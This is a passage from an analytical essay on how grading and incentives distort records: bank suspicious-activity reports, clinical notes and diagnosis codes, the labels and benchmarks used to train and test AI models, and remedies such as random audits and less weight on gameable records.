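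Suppose a report costs $50 and investigators uncover one in ten unreported cases of laundering. Leaving aside the cost of monitoring, the bank reports transfers with the warning sign once the fine exceeds $6,000. Transfers without the sign have only a 1 in 892 chance of being laundering, so the bank reports them only if the fine exceeds $446,000. Then it reports every transfer. The additional 892 reports include one more launderer, but investigators can no longer tell where to look first.

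Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, and possibly a fee for each report, so that banks bear some of the cost of needless reports. In the model, banks are honest informants, and a bigger fine only makes them less selective about what they report.

His evidence from the United States is consistent with the argument but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failures to report grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks' filings rose steeply. Yet prosecutions with money laundering as the main offence peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". But these are national trends, and prosecutions can also fall because prosecutors bring other charges or investigators turn to other crimes, as many did after the September 2001 attacks.

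### Two studies of Italian banks

In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) tested whether pressure from supervisors leads banks to file worthless reports. They followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports than similar banks that had not been inspected. The increase came from inspections that led to action, ranging from a reprimand to a proposed fine. Reports that the authorities rated as high-risk also increased, which suggests that the additional reports were not all worthless.

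The unadjusted averages are slightly less favourable. Inspected banks went from filing 22 reports a quarter to 40. The number the authority rated high-risk rose from 12 to 19, so their share fell from about 55% to 47%. A few very large banks dominate these averages, so the drop may mean little. But it illustrates how investigators can receive more high-risk reports and still have to read more reports to find each one.

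Gara and colleagues worked for the institutions that carried out the inspections, and those institutions did not choose banks at random. The study measured report quality by the authority's rating, which combines an algorithm with analysts' judgement. Banks classed about 65% of their own reports as high-risk, compared with the authority's 50%. A stronger test would track whether the reports led to investigations and convictions.

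dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion from Italian data for 2009 to 2012. Italy had just told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk and less on standard criteria, in the hope of fewer false alarms. The study finds that false alarms probably increased instead, and infers from its theoretical model that banks missed fewer real cases. The two studies can both be right, because a system with many false alarms can still produce some valuable extra reports when inspectors call.

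### How useful American reports are

The number of suspicious activity reports filed rose from 4.3 million in the 2022 fiscal year to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A few banks file a large share of them. The largest file more than 500 reports a day, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week, according to Butler's *More SARs, not better ones* (2026).

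Of the criminal investigations that the tax authority, the IRS, opened in 2025, 11.7% began with a report that banks and other businesses must file by law, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. In 88.6% of the cases it opened, the main suspect had at least one such filing. The share of investigations that the reports helped lies between these two figures, because a report can help an investigation that began some other way, but a filing on the main suspect may have contributed nothing.

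In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 people who search the reports, 90% said the data helped them find new leads, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, which wants to abolish the reporting law, points out in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) that the share of IRS investigations starting from these filings has fallen four years in a row. Dilution could explain the decline, but the share would also fall if the IRS had found more of its cases elsewhere. Better data may not exist, because law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports or whether they affect the outcome of a case, according to a finding by the congressional audit office described in ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

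The evidence that US banks file suspicious activity reports defensively is mainly testimony. Jim Richards, who once ran Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering programme, told Butler, "You're not going to get in trouble from filing too much." Treasury officials have acknowledged that a perceived duty to report every borderline case "flooded the system with noise" (PYMNTS). In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators issued guidance meant to reduce unnecessary filings (JD Supra, *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*). In July 2026 FinCEN's director said that Treasury leaders were also discussing the filing thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). Higher thresholds would reduce the number of reports, but above the threshold a bank would still have more to fear from missing a report than from filing a needless one.

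### Software that writes and grades bank reports

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts the narratives and scores them before an investigator edits them. One AI agent writes the draft. Another judges whether it is coherent and contains what regulators expect, and checks amounts, dates and identities against the original transaction data. That last check is an advantage over software that grades therapy notes without access to the session. It matters because general-purpose models invented transactions and interactions in complex cases when the team asked them to write narratives directly.

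Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts, giving them an average of 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for time savings. The paper converts these ratings to percentages, describing the drafts as 70% complete and the time saved as around 61%. However, a rating doesn't measure time. The same conversion would have produced a saving of 20% even if all six had given the lowest possible mark of 1. The ratings suggest that the drafts were moderately helpful to the people who file reports, but they don't show whether the police would have learned more from them.

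Cheaper drafting could also worsen over-reporting. In the example above, if software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $446,000 to $44,600. Takáts anticipated this in 2006, and Richards now expects AI agents to bring more reports, "not necessarily better and fewer".

A grader that rewards the same structure in every narrative might do further damage by discouraging investigators from expressing degrees of suspicion. An investigator can write that a pattern is odd but probably innocent, a distinction that Takáts's model leaves out. If the software marks such hedging down, investigators may remove it, and their reports will become more like the yes-or-no signals in the model. This is inference, since there appears to be no study of how bank investigators' writing changed after their employer introduced a grader.

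### Scoring service calls

Call-scoring software usually transcribes a recording and checks the transcript against a scorecard. The scorecard typically includes a greeting, an identity check, any legally required statement, an expression of sympathy and an offer of further help. Some programs also measure silence, interruptions or tone of voice.

Because the software has a recording of the conversation, an agent can't take credit for a warning that isn't on it. But agents can still change what they say to suit the scorecard. An agent who has learned that sympathy earns points may tell a caller who only wants a new card that this must be very frustrating. The transcript is accurate, but the sympathy in it is now weak evidence of how the agent handled the problem.

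An agent can still enter a false record after the call, when choosing a code such as "resolved". The recording may show that the customer agreed the problem was solved, but not whether the promised refund arrived. A company could test whether scoring improves results for customers by introducing it for a random half of its teams and comparing repeat calls, cancellations and completed refunds between the two halves. No published field study appears to have done this, or to have otherwise tested whether customers get better results as automated scores rise. Any account of how agents respond to scoring is therefore inferred from theory and from experiments on other kinds of work.

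### Security reports and audits

Security analysts, who investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers, may soon write for automated graders too. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) presents a system that uses a checklist based on practitioners' knowledge to score analysts' reports and give feedback. One motivation for the work is that analysts find it stressful to write to exact guidelines. The paper examines whether a language model can evaluate reports as practitioners would, but not how analysts will write once they know the checklist.

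It is hard to find confirmed cases of people trying to satisfy software when they produce evidence for a security, safety or police audit. People have falsified such records for human inspectors, but those cases are little help in judging what automated grading adds.

In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The claims remain unproven. Delve disputes them and attributes the similarity between its customers' reports to standard industry templates (Inc.). Similar wording can't settle the matter, so an auditor would have to test whether each company's safeguards exist and work.

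## What AI learns from altered records, and how they distort its tests

An insurer or auditor may look at a record once, but AI developers can reuse it for years. Old notes and codes are cheap training material because clinicians have already written them, but developers usually can't go back and examine the patients to check them. If a grader has changed what clinicians wrote, the change can pass into both an AI model and the test meant to reveal the model's mistakes.

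### Three routes from a record into AI

AI scribes learn from clinicians' past notes, as did NYUTron, the model that graded trainees' notes at NYU Langone. If clinicians have learned to end every note with "all questions answered" to satisfy a checklist, a scribe trained on those notes will tend to end its drafts the same way, even when the patient asked nothing.

AI tools can also alter the text before it becomes training material. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three language models student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's comments, and asked for several kinds of revision. The models changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps" America was not ready for the cars. The corrected version dropped the "perhaps" and reversed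 the comparison. A tool that changed "possible nerve damage" to "nerve damage" while tidying a clinical note would do similar harm, though this study tested only essays.

AI systems use diagnosis codes mostly as labels. In 2025, Shmatko and colleagues published a model that learns from long sequences of people's diagnosis codes. Its developers acknowledge that it also learns patterns that come only from how the data were collected, according to *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026). Software also increasingly chooses the codes. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes ProFees, a system Oracle has put into production for coding office visits. When software codes directly from the note, an invented sentence can become a code without a human coder reading it.

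Human notes also serve as the standard for judging AI. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), specialists wrote "Gold" notes from recordings of patient visits, and raters compared these with an AI scribe's notes for the same visits. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the scribe's 4.20. Using the notes already in the patients' files would be cheaper, but a scribe could then lose marks for leaving out an examination that the doctor recorded but never performed.

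### A perfect detector tested against inflated codes

The hospital system that an insurer audited for Wennberg and colleagues illustrates how bad labels distort a test. In 2024 it coded 23.5% of maternity admissions with anemia, but fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. Suppose that exactly 20% of the codes are valid, the audit is representative, and no real case went uncoded. Then, of every 1,000 women admitted, 235 have the code and 47 have anemia.

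Now suppose that a developer tests two programs on these women. One detects anemia perfectly, and the other reproduces the hospital's coding perfectly.

| | Detects anemia | Copies the coding |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, per 1,000 | 47 | 235 |
| **Tested against the codes** | | |
| Share of "positives" found | 20% | 100% |
| Ranking measure (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Tested against the illness** | | |
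| Share of real cases found | 100% | 100% |
| Share of flagged women who are ill | 100% | 20% |

A developer who has only the codes will choose the program that raises 188 false alarms over the perfect detector. A bigger test set from the same hospitals wouldn't help, because it would contain the same error in the same proportion.

The perfect detector's score would also change over time for no medical reason. The hospital system coded only 2.9% of maternity admissions with anemia in 2022. If all of those codes were valid and the real rate was already 4.7%, the detector would have flagged every woman with a code, but 38% of the women it flagged would have had no code, so it would have seemed to overdiagnose anemia. By 2024, it would have seemed to miss four cases in five.

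The audited hospital system was an extreme case, and it is also unrealistic to expect a program to copy the codes perfectly. It could do so only if the coding followed a pattern visible in the data, such as which doctor delivered the baby or whether someone ordered a second blood count. Real models may learn some of that pattern and some signs of the illness, and both raise their scores when they are tested against the codes.

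### Labels checked against blood tests

Jeong and colleagues could measure the effect of imperfect labels in real data because UK Biobank, a large British research project, tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. The researchers compared the blood results with the medical records of 186,449 participants, looking for diagnoses or relevant prescriptions.

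The researchers then trained models to pick out people with no recorded diagnosis who should be tested. The models had the same inputs, but some learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results. Each model selected the 10% of people it rated most likely to be ill.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with blood results in the disease range but no record of it | 19% | 32% | 62% |
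| Share of those people with a record five years later | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found by the model trained on records | 26% | 23% | 29% |

For anemia, the model trained on blood results needed 11 tests to find each case and the one trained on records needed 15. Choosing people at random would have taken 33, so the model trained on records was still useful.

The choice of test mattered too. Most developers don't have blood results for everyone, so they may score a model on how well it predicts whom doctors later diagnose. Jeong and colleagues also trained models to predict these later diagnoses. Of the anemia models they compared, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose hemoglobin was already low, so a developer who relied on later diagnoses would have picked the wrong model. This result came from real patients' data, unlike those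 from the invented programs above.

A doctor may reasonably leave a borderline value uncoded, since one low result isn't a diagnosis. Among people who still had no record of anemia and were retested a few years later, only 26% still had low hemoglobin, which weakens the claim that the records missed real illness. But borderline cases don't explain the shortfall for the model trained on records, which grew from 29% to 48% when Jeong and colleagues counted only clearly low hemoglobin.

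The errors in these British records were mostly omissions, and the study does not link them to a grader. A grader that prompted doctors to record real anemia would have improved the labels. Fuller recording helps AI in this way, provided developers know when it began. Otherwise, a model trained on records from before and after the change may treat an old record with no anemia code as proof that the patient was well.

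### Data about clinicians as well as patients

Even an accurate record reflects how clinicians work. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted survival better than its result did.

Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal in a 4 am test, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count and 91.4% for patients with an abnormally high one. The normal result at 4 am was a worse sign because doctors seldom test people in the middle of the night unless they are worried about them, so the time of a test reflects the doctor's judgement.

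Agniel and colleagues don't regard such traces as noise, because a model can use them to make better predictions. But the traces depend on hospital routine. If the hospital moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, a test at that hour would no longer be a strong sign of serious illness, and a model that relied on the hour would overestimate the risk to ordinary patients.

Researchers can also mistake the effects of hospital routine for biology. Glucose levels in critically ill patients appeared to follow a daily rhythm, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern arose because staff tested sicker patients more often, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*.

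Payment can affect records in a similar way. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of two fluids for treating sepsis, albumin and the cheaper crystalloids. Because albumin costs more, patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis even when they are only moderately ill. Among patients on crystalloids, only the worst cases get the code. A researcher who selects patients by the code will therefore compare moderately ill people on albumin with very ill people on crystalloids. Albumin will look better than it is, even if every code is correct.

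Models can rely on clinicians' judgement so heavily that they are of little use before treatment begins, when a prediction would help most. In a 2024 study that Jeong and colleagues cite, a model for predicting sepsis did much worse when researchers tested it only on data from before treatment. Part of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### When habits change after training

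A model trained on records that reflect one set of habits can fail when people adopt another, most clearly when new codes come into use. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* found that language models failed to produce codes that were missing from their training data, such as the one for a personal history of COVID-19. The paper attributes these failures to the gap in the training data rather than to any misunderstanding of the notes. More generally, *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* reports a strong link between changes over time in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, and changes in the performance of models trained on it.

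A model's score can fall without the model getting worse, however. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that predicts which bills an insurer will refuse. Over a year of later bills, its main score dropped from 0.881 to 0.777. But refusals also fell from 44.8% to 33.0% of bill items, and that score tends to drop when the predicted outcome becomes rarer. A ranking measure without this weakness dropped by only 0.035. The model did noticeably worse on bills from clinicians who weren't in its training data (0.677 on the main score), which suggests that it had partly learned patterns specific to the people writing the bills.

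Such a model could also change the refusals it predicts. If a clinic's staff rewrote every bill that the model marked as risky, and the insurer then paid, the next year's data would show bills with risky features being paid. A model retrained on that data might stop flagging them.

### How retraining settles on a wrong answer

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analysed this kind of loop in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on new data, but the new model changes people's behaviour again.

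Retraining has settled when training on the data that a model's use produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this will happen if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data, and if the formula for measuring error is smooth and has a single, sharply defined minimum. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may cycle forever. Later work, including *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), shows that retraining also settles in other cases.

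A model that retraining no longer changes need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time after a neutral forecast of 50%, and 0.3 percentage points more often for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining settles on a forecast of 64.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. Yet a forecast of 75% would have a slightly lower average squared error. That forecast would be too high, since the coin would land heads only 67.5% of the time, but it would also make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

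With medical records there is a more basic problem, because the outcome on which the model is retrained is often a code. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, models a loop in which part of the outcome depends on the model and part does not. Applied to anemia codes, a simple version is:

rate of codes = s + βp

Here s is the part that would exist without the model, p is the rate that the model predicts, and β is the strength of the feedback. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining settles at:

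p = s / (1 − β)

Suppose that 4.7% of women have anemia and the first model predicts that rate. Doctors code every real case, but the software's suggestions also lead them to add codes to healthy women, at 0.8 times the predicted rate. The next year's coded rate is 4.7 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 8.5%. Retraining the model on each year's codes raises the coded rate to 11.5%, then 13.9%, until it levels off at 23.5%. The predictions then match the codes, so a developer would see no error, but they overstate the illness fivefold. The arithmetic holds only if no woman's real risk is above 20%, since a fivefold increase would otherwise take her past 100%. The example uses 0.8 to reproduce the audited hospital system's rate, and there is no evidence that retraining caused the rise there.

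Hardt is more optimistic than this example suggests, because the order of the patients stays the same. A woman with a real risk of 2% ends up with a predicted risk of 10%, and one with a real risk of 4% ends up with 20%. If a hospital wants only to know whom to test first, the inflated model works as well as the original. Hardt also proves that shrinking the predictions in each round, a standard technique, can make retraining settle even when the feedback is very strong. But an insurer that pays for each diagnosis, or a health department that counts cases, also needs the risk figures themselves to be accurate.

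The ranking of patients by risk stays correct only if the feedback is equally strong for everyone. Suppose one hospital displays the software's suggestions and another doesn't. A woman with a real risk of 2% at the first hospital ends up at 10%, while a woman with a real risk of 5% at the second stays at 5%, so the healthier woman is ranked as sicker. In Frankel and Kartik's model of exaggeration, records also became hard to correct once writers differed in how much they exaggerated.

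What Hardt calls the stable signal is whatever would appear in the data without the model, which is not necessarily the truth. If managers have already persuaded doctors to record anemia in healthy women, those codes are part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve them. The same applies to language models that learn partly from their own output. Hardt shows that if a fixed share of each new batch of training text comes from a reliable outside source, the model moves steadily towards that source. With a 20% share, about 11% of the original gap between them remains after ten rounds. For an AI scribe, the outside source would be clinicians' notes, so if those clinicians write to satisfy a checklist, the scribe will end up doing the same.

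A developer who has kept the earlier models can sometimes work out how strong the feedback is. In the example, the prediction rose by about 3.8 points in the first retraining and 3.0 in the second. Dividing the second rise by the first gives a feedback strength of 0.8, and subtracting 0.8 × 4.7 from 8.46 recovers the original 4.7%. As Hardt points out, this method fails if the outside signal or people's response to the model changes between rounds. Both would probably change in a hospital.

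### Tracing a grader's effect into a working model

Separate studies support most of the steps by which a grader could make a model faulty. Kaiser's records changed with its targets, and Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on imperfect records miss patients. So it is plausible that codes inflated to satisfy graders have damaged models that hospitals now use, but none of the studies discussed here traces one grader's influence through the records to a deployed model's errors.

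*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method but points to other causes. It examines a model at the Veterans Health Administration, the US government's health system for military veterans, that estimates the chance that each of more than 5 million patients will die or be hospitalized within 90 days. The share of high-risk patients who died or were hospitalized in that period fell from 18.3% for scores from 2016 to 14.3% for scores from 2020.

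Kolla and colleagues checked which of the model's inputs had changed. Use of services, laboratory values and vital signs had shifted, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but diagnoses had changed little, so drift in coding is unlikely to explain the decline. Much of the decline may reflect a drop in deaths and hospital stays, from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The model always flags the top tenth of patients, and it caught about 48% of these events at both the start and the end of the period, so the same number of flags contained fewer of them.

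*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) describes a German family doctor whose patient has borderline blood pressure. The doctor picks the code for hypertension because it is the closest one available and justifies the monitoring visit, while a vaguer code might prompt a query from the regional billing body. An AI system trained on many such records would overestimate how common hypertension is, and its suggestions could then lead to more of the same codes. Stummer says this analysis is theoretical and not based on observed failures of working systems.

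Researchers studying false codes have often had to create them. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) introduces software that generates realistic patients and then adds diagnoses they don't have. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) uses simulated upcoding of ten groups of conditions, including diabetes and heart failure, that contribute most to the coding gap between private Medicare plans and traditional Medicare. Simulation lets researchers know which codes are false, but it can't show how often real models have learned from false ones.

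Dementia would be a good place to look for a real case. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (2025) argues that diagnosis codes reflect institutional policies, incentives and record software as well as illness, and that this distorts the training of AI. Medicare added dementia back to its payment formula in 2020, so a researcher could take a dementia model trained on earlier codes and compare its errors in private plans and traditional Medicare before and after that change. Ideally, the researcher would measure those errors against memory tests given for research.

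### Eleven AI scribes against human note-takers

In April 2026 Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues published a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, as HealthDay (2026) reports. Both worked from audio recordings of the same five standardised primary care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes on ten qualities, each worth up to 5 points, without knowing which notes came from AI.

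The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, at 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50, but that case was far from typical. Across all the cases, the scribes trailed most on thoroughness (by 1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). Even if they had trailed by 1.03 points on each of the other seven criteria, the total gap would be only about 10.5 points, less than half the gap for back pain.

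The rating scale was a modified version of PDQI-9, a standard measure of the quality of clinical notes. Only one of the original's nine items measures whether the note is true. A rater can judge thoroughness and organisation from the text alone, so a scribe that invented a plausible examination might gain points for thoroughness and lose none for accuracy. Raters could avoid this by checking each note against the recording, but HealthDay doesn't report whether they did.

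Even so, this test is better than most, because the researchers can check the notes against recordings of standardised cases and the human note-takers had no bill to justify. But raters have their own idea of a good note, and many clinicians formed theirs while writing for insurers and auditors. If raters expect a full list of negative findings because payers used to demand one, a short and accurate AI note will seem less thorough. The study's results do not show that this happened.

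The AI notes did better than the human notes in the earlier comparison of 18 pairs from real appointments. The choice of scribe may explain some of the difference, but so may the human notes used for comparison. A busy clinician's note is easier to beat than one written from a recording by someone with no patient waiting. Whether AI seems to write better or worse notes than doctors therefore depends a good deal on which human notes the researchers chose.

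### Humanity's Last Exam

Tests of general AI ability can have the same fault. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from the Center for AI Safety and its partners, has become a common way to compare leading language models. The experts who wrote the questions knew they were writing for a machine, because they had to write questions that AI models failed. A question could meet that requirement because it was hard or because its official answer was wrong.

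A filter like this concentrates mistakes even if every expert is honest. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answers. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so only 190 of those survive. The models almost never match a wrong answer, so nearly all 50 faulty questions survive. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models could answer 90% of the sound questions, the share would be 34%. The remaining questions therefore need more careful checking when better models do the filtering.

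Later checks found many errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found 16 whose official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, which its researchers reported to the organisers. The chemistry and biology share falls between the example's 21% and 34%, while the physics share, about 16%, is lower. Neither figure proves that the filter caused the errors. Questions at the edge of human knowledge are hard to get right even without a filter, and a fair comparison would need questions that the same experts wrote and the models answered correctly.

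The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outside and in-house experts checked all 2,500 questions. The team passed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. It revised questions for ambiguous wording, missing conditions and faulty notation as well as wrong answers, and it left questions as uncertain when its experts couldn't settle them. The counts therefore don't mean that almost three quarters of the official answers were wrong.

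Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. On questions whose wording or official answer had been faulty, their average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points, so the original exam had been marking many good answers as wrong. But Alibaba also develops AI models, and the team used several companies' models to look for errors and suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' agreement on an answer swayed them, some of the increase would come from changing the exam to match the models' answers.

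Wrong official answers also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 16% of the answers in a set are wrong, a model that gets every question right will score about 84%. A model that scores 95% must have matched many of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen them in training. In the same way, errors in the anemia codes let the invented program that copied them outscore the one that was right.

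*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a similar test with more checks. A question qualified if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Contributors had to write out a full solution, which in several cases exposed a mistake in their own question. Many also revised questions, and sometimes answers, after seeing the models' replies. This can correct an error, but it also lets a contributor keep adjusting a question until the models fail. Such a filter should leave the most mistakes among the questions that no model solved, and the organisers sent all of these back to their contributors for another review.

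## What keeps graded records informative

Nobody can rerun a medical visit to check its record, whereas the organisers of an AI test can send a doubtful question back to its author. People who rely on graded records therefore have to collect other evidence while it still exists, or reduce the incentive to write something false. Researchers have tested some ways of doing this, but seldom on records graded by software.

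### Checking records against the event

A random audit directly changes what a false entry is worth. Suppose a false sentence raises a bill by $50, about the difference Cigna gives for one visit level. An auditor compares a share a of all entries with recordings or test results. A doctor caught with a false entry repays the $50 and also pays a penalty F. If the check never misses, the expected gain is:

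gain = 50 − a(50 + F)

| Share of entries checked | Gain with a $200 penalty | Gain with a $1,000 penalty | Penalty at which the gain is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $47.50 | $39.50 | $4,950 |
| 5% | $37.50 | −$2.50 | $950 |
| 20% | $0 | −$160 | $200 |

If the check catches only half of false entries, the penalty needed at a 5% audit rate rises from $950 to $1,950. A small audit does little to deter a single false entry, but it works better against repeated ones. A doctor who makes 100 false entries has a 63% chance of being caught even if the auditor checks only 1% of entries.

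An insurer could also apply the error rate in the sample to the whole year's bills. If 10 of 100 sampled entries were false, the doctor would repay $50 on a tenth of all such entries. On average this recovers the entire gain, however few entries the auditor checks, but an estimate from a small sample could be far too high or too low for an individual doctor.

Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) did this kind of check in two American emergency departments, in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*. Observers followed and audio-recorded nine trainee doctors during 180 visits. The doctors believed the study was about how they spent their time. Excluding entries too vague to check, the observers confirmed 53% of the body systems that the notes listed as examined. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems that the doctors claimed to have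 asked about. That figure counts a stock statement that all other systems were negative as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without the stock statement, the figure is 54%.

The unconfirmed examinations were mostly ones that mattered little to the patient. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Payment rules at the time rewarded long lists of body systems, so the doctors may have examined what the patient needed and recorded the rest for billing. But the study had no comparison group without those rules, and its observers, mostly undergraduates, may have missed some quick examinations.

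Other comparisons have found that records leave out a great deal. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, includes a study that checked records against audio recordings. The records included only 31% of the advice doctors gave about smoking and 29% of their counselling about alcohol, but they almost never listed advice that was not on the recording.

Auditors should therefore count omissions as well as false entries. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of entries, imposes the $950 penalty, and wrongly rejects 4% of the true entries it checks because the doctor examined the patient in silence. Each true entry costs an honest doctor about $2 on average, so a doctor who gains nothing by recording a finding has a reason to leave it out.

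### Privacy and the choice of sample

Recordings contain things patients may never have wanted in a file. GAO warns of data breaches and says patients may not always know they are being recorded. Privacy concerns also led three of the twelve doctors in Berdahl and colleagues' study to withdraw after learning its real purpose, which removed a quarter of the visits. If doctors with more to hide are more likely to withdraw, a voluntary audit will make records look more accurate than they are.

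A clinic could limit the privacy risk of recording visits by having software choose one visit in fifty at random after the doctor signs the note, and delete the other recordings. A breach would then expose about 2% of the visits, and doctors could not write more carefully for the ones that auditors will check. Patients would still have to consent, and the visits of those who refuse may differ from the rest. Recordings also miss silent examinations, so auditors would need a laboratory result or a repeat examination to check some of the sampled notes.

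Random selection matters because ordinary reviews often cover only unusual notes. In *Why Clear Clinical Notes Matter (and Why Longer Isn't Better)*, UTHealth Houston tells its clinicians that payers scan documentation with software and that human reviewers read records only when something stands out. A doctor can avoid human review by making every note look normal.

An audit may also find that the software is at fault. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Allison Oakes of Trilliant Health suggests that checking billed visits could show that an ambient scribe needs retuning. Correcting one program could improve thousands of notes without punishing anyone.

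### Giving a gameable record less weight

A grader can also reduce exaggeration by relying less on the record. In the earlier model of overstatement, let w be the weight that the grader gives each point in the record, so that w replaces the reward b. Keep Var(t) at 1 and Var(g) at 0.25, with no correlation between them. Once the grader has corrected for the average overstatement, its average squared error is:

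error = (1 − w)² + 0.25w⁴

The first term comes from discounting real differences between patients, and the second from differences in how much doctors exaggerate. The second term contains w⁴ because a larger weight makes doctors exaggerate more and also makes the grader rely more on what they write.

A grader that takes records at face value gives them a weight of 1. Repeatedly refitting the weight as doctors respond brings it to about 0.85, which is the best weight for the records doctors write in response to it. Frankel and Kartik prove that a grader that can commit to a weight in advance should choose a lower one, which here is about 0.77.

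They divide the error into the part that remains even when the grader makes the best possible use of the records and the part that comes from using them less well than it could.

| Weight | Error left by muddled records | Error from misusing the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 0.85 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.152 |
| 0.77 | 0.129 | 0.011 | 0.141 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Rounding explains why the third row appears not to add up.)

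A weight of 0.85 lets the grader make the best use of the records as they are, so lowering it slightly loses almost no useful information. But the same small change reduces exaggeration straight away. Lowering the weight further is worthwhile until the growing loss from ignoring good information matches the benefit of cleaner records.

The improvement removes only between 7% and 8% of the error, and it is hard to maintain. A statistician who analysed the cleaner records written under a weight of 0.77 would recommend raising it to 0.87. If the developer agreed, doctors would exaggerate more and the weight would drift back towards 0.85. Competition adds to the temptation to raise the weight, because a bank that ignores useful credit data loses out to banks that use it. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that government intervention could help. Medicare is well placed to commit to a lower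 weight because it sets its own payment formula.

A weight of 0.77 also penalizes honest writers. A patient who is 2 points sicker than average counts as only 1.54 points sicker, so a clinic that treats many very ill patients would be underpaid even if its records were perfect.

### The Kenya experiment

A grader can also give less weight to the items people can change most easily. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built a phone app that resembled local lending apps, which judge borrowers by how they use their phones. The app logged calls, texts and other activity without recording their content.

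In some weeks, participants had no reason to change how they used their phones. In others, the team paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, for example by offering them 3 shillings for every text they sent. Each US cent offered per text produced about 25 extra texts a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5.

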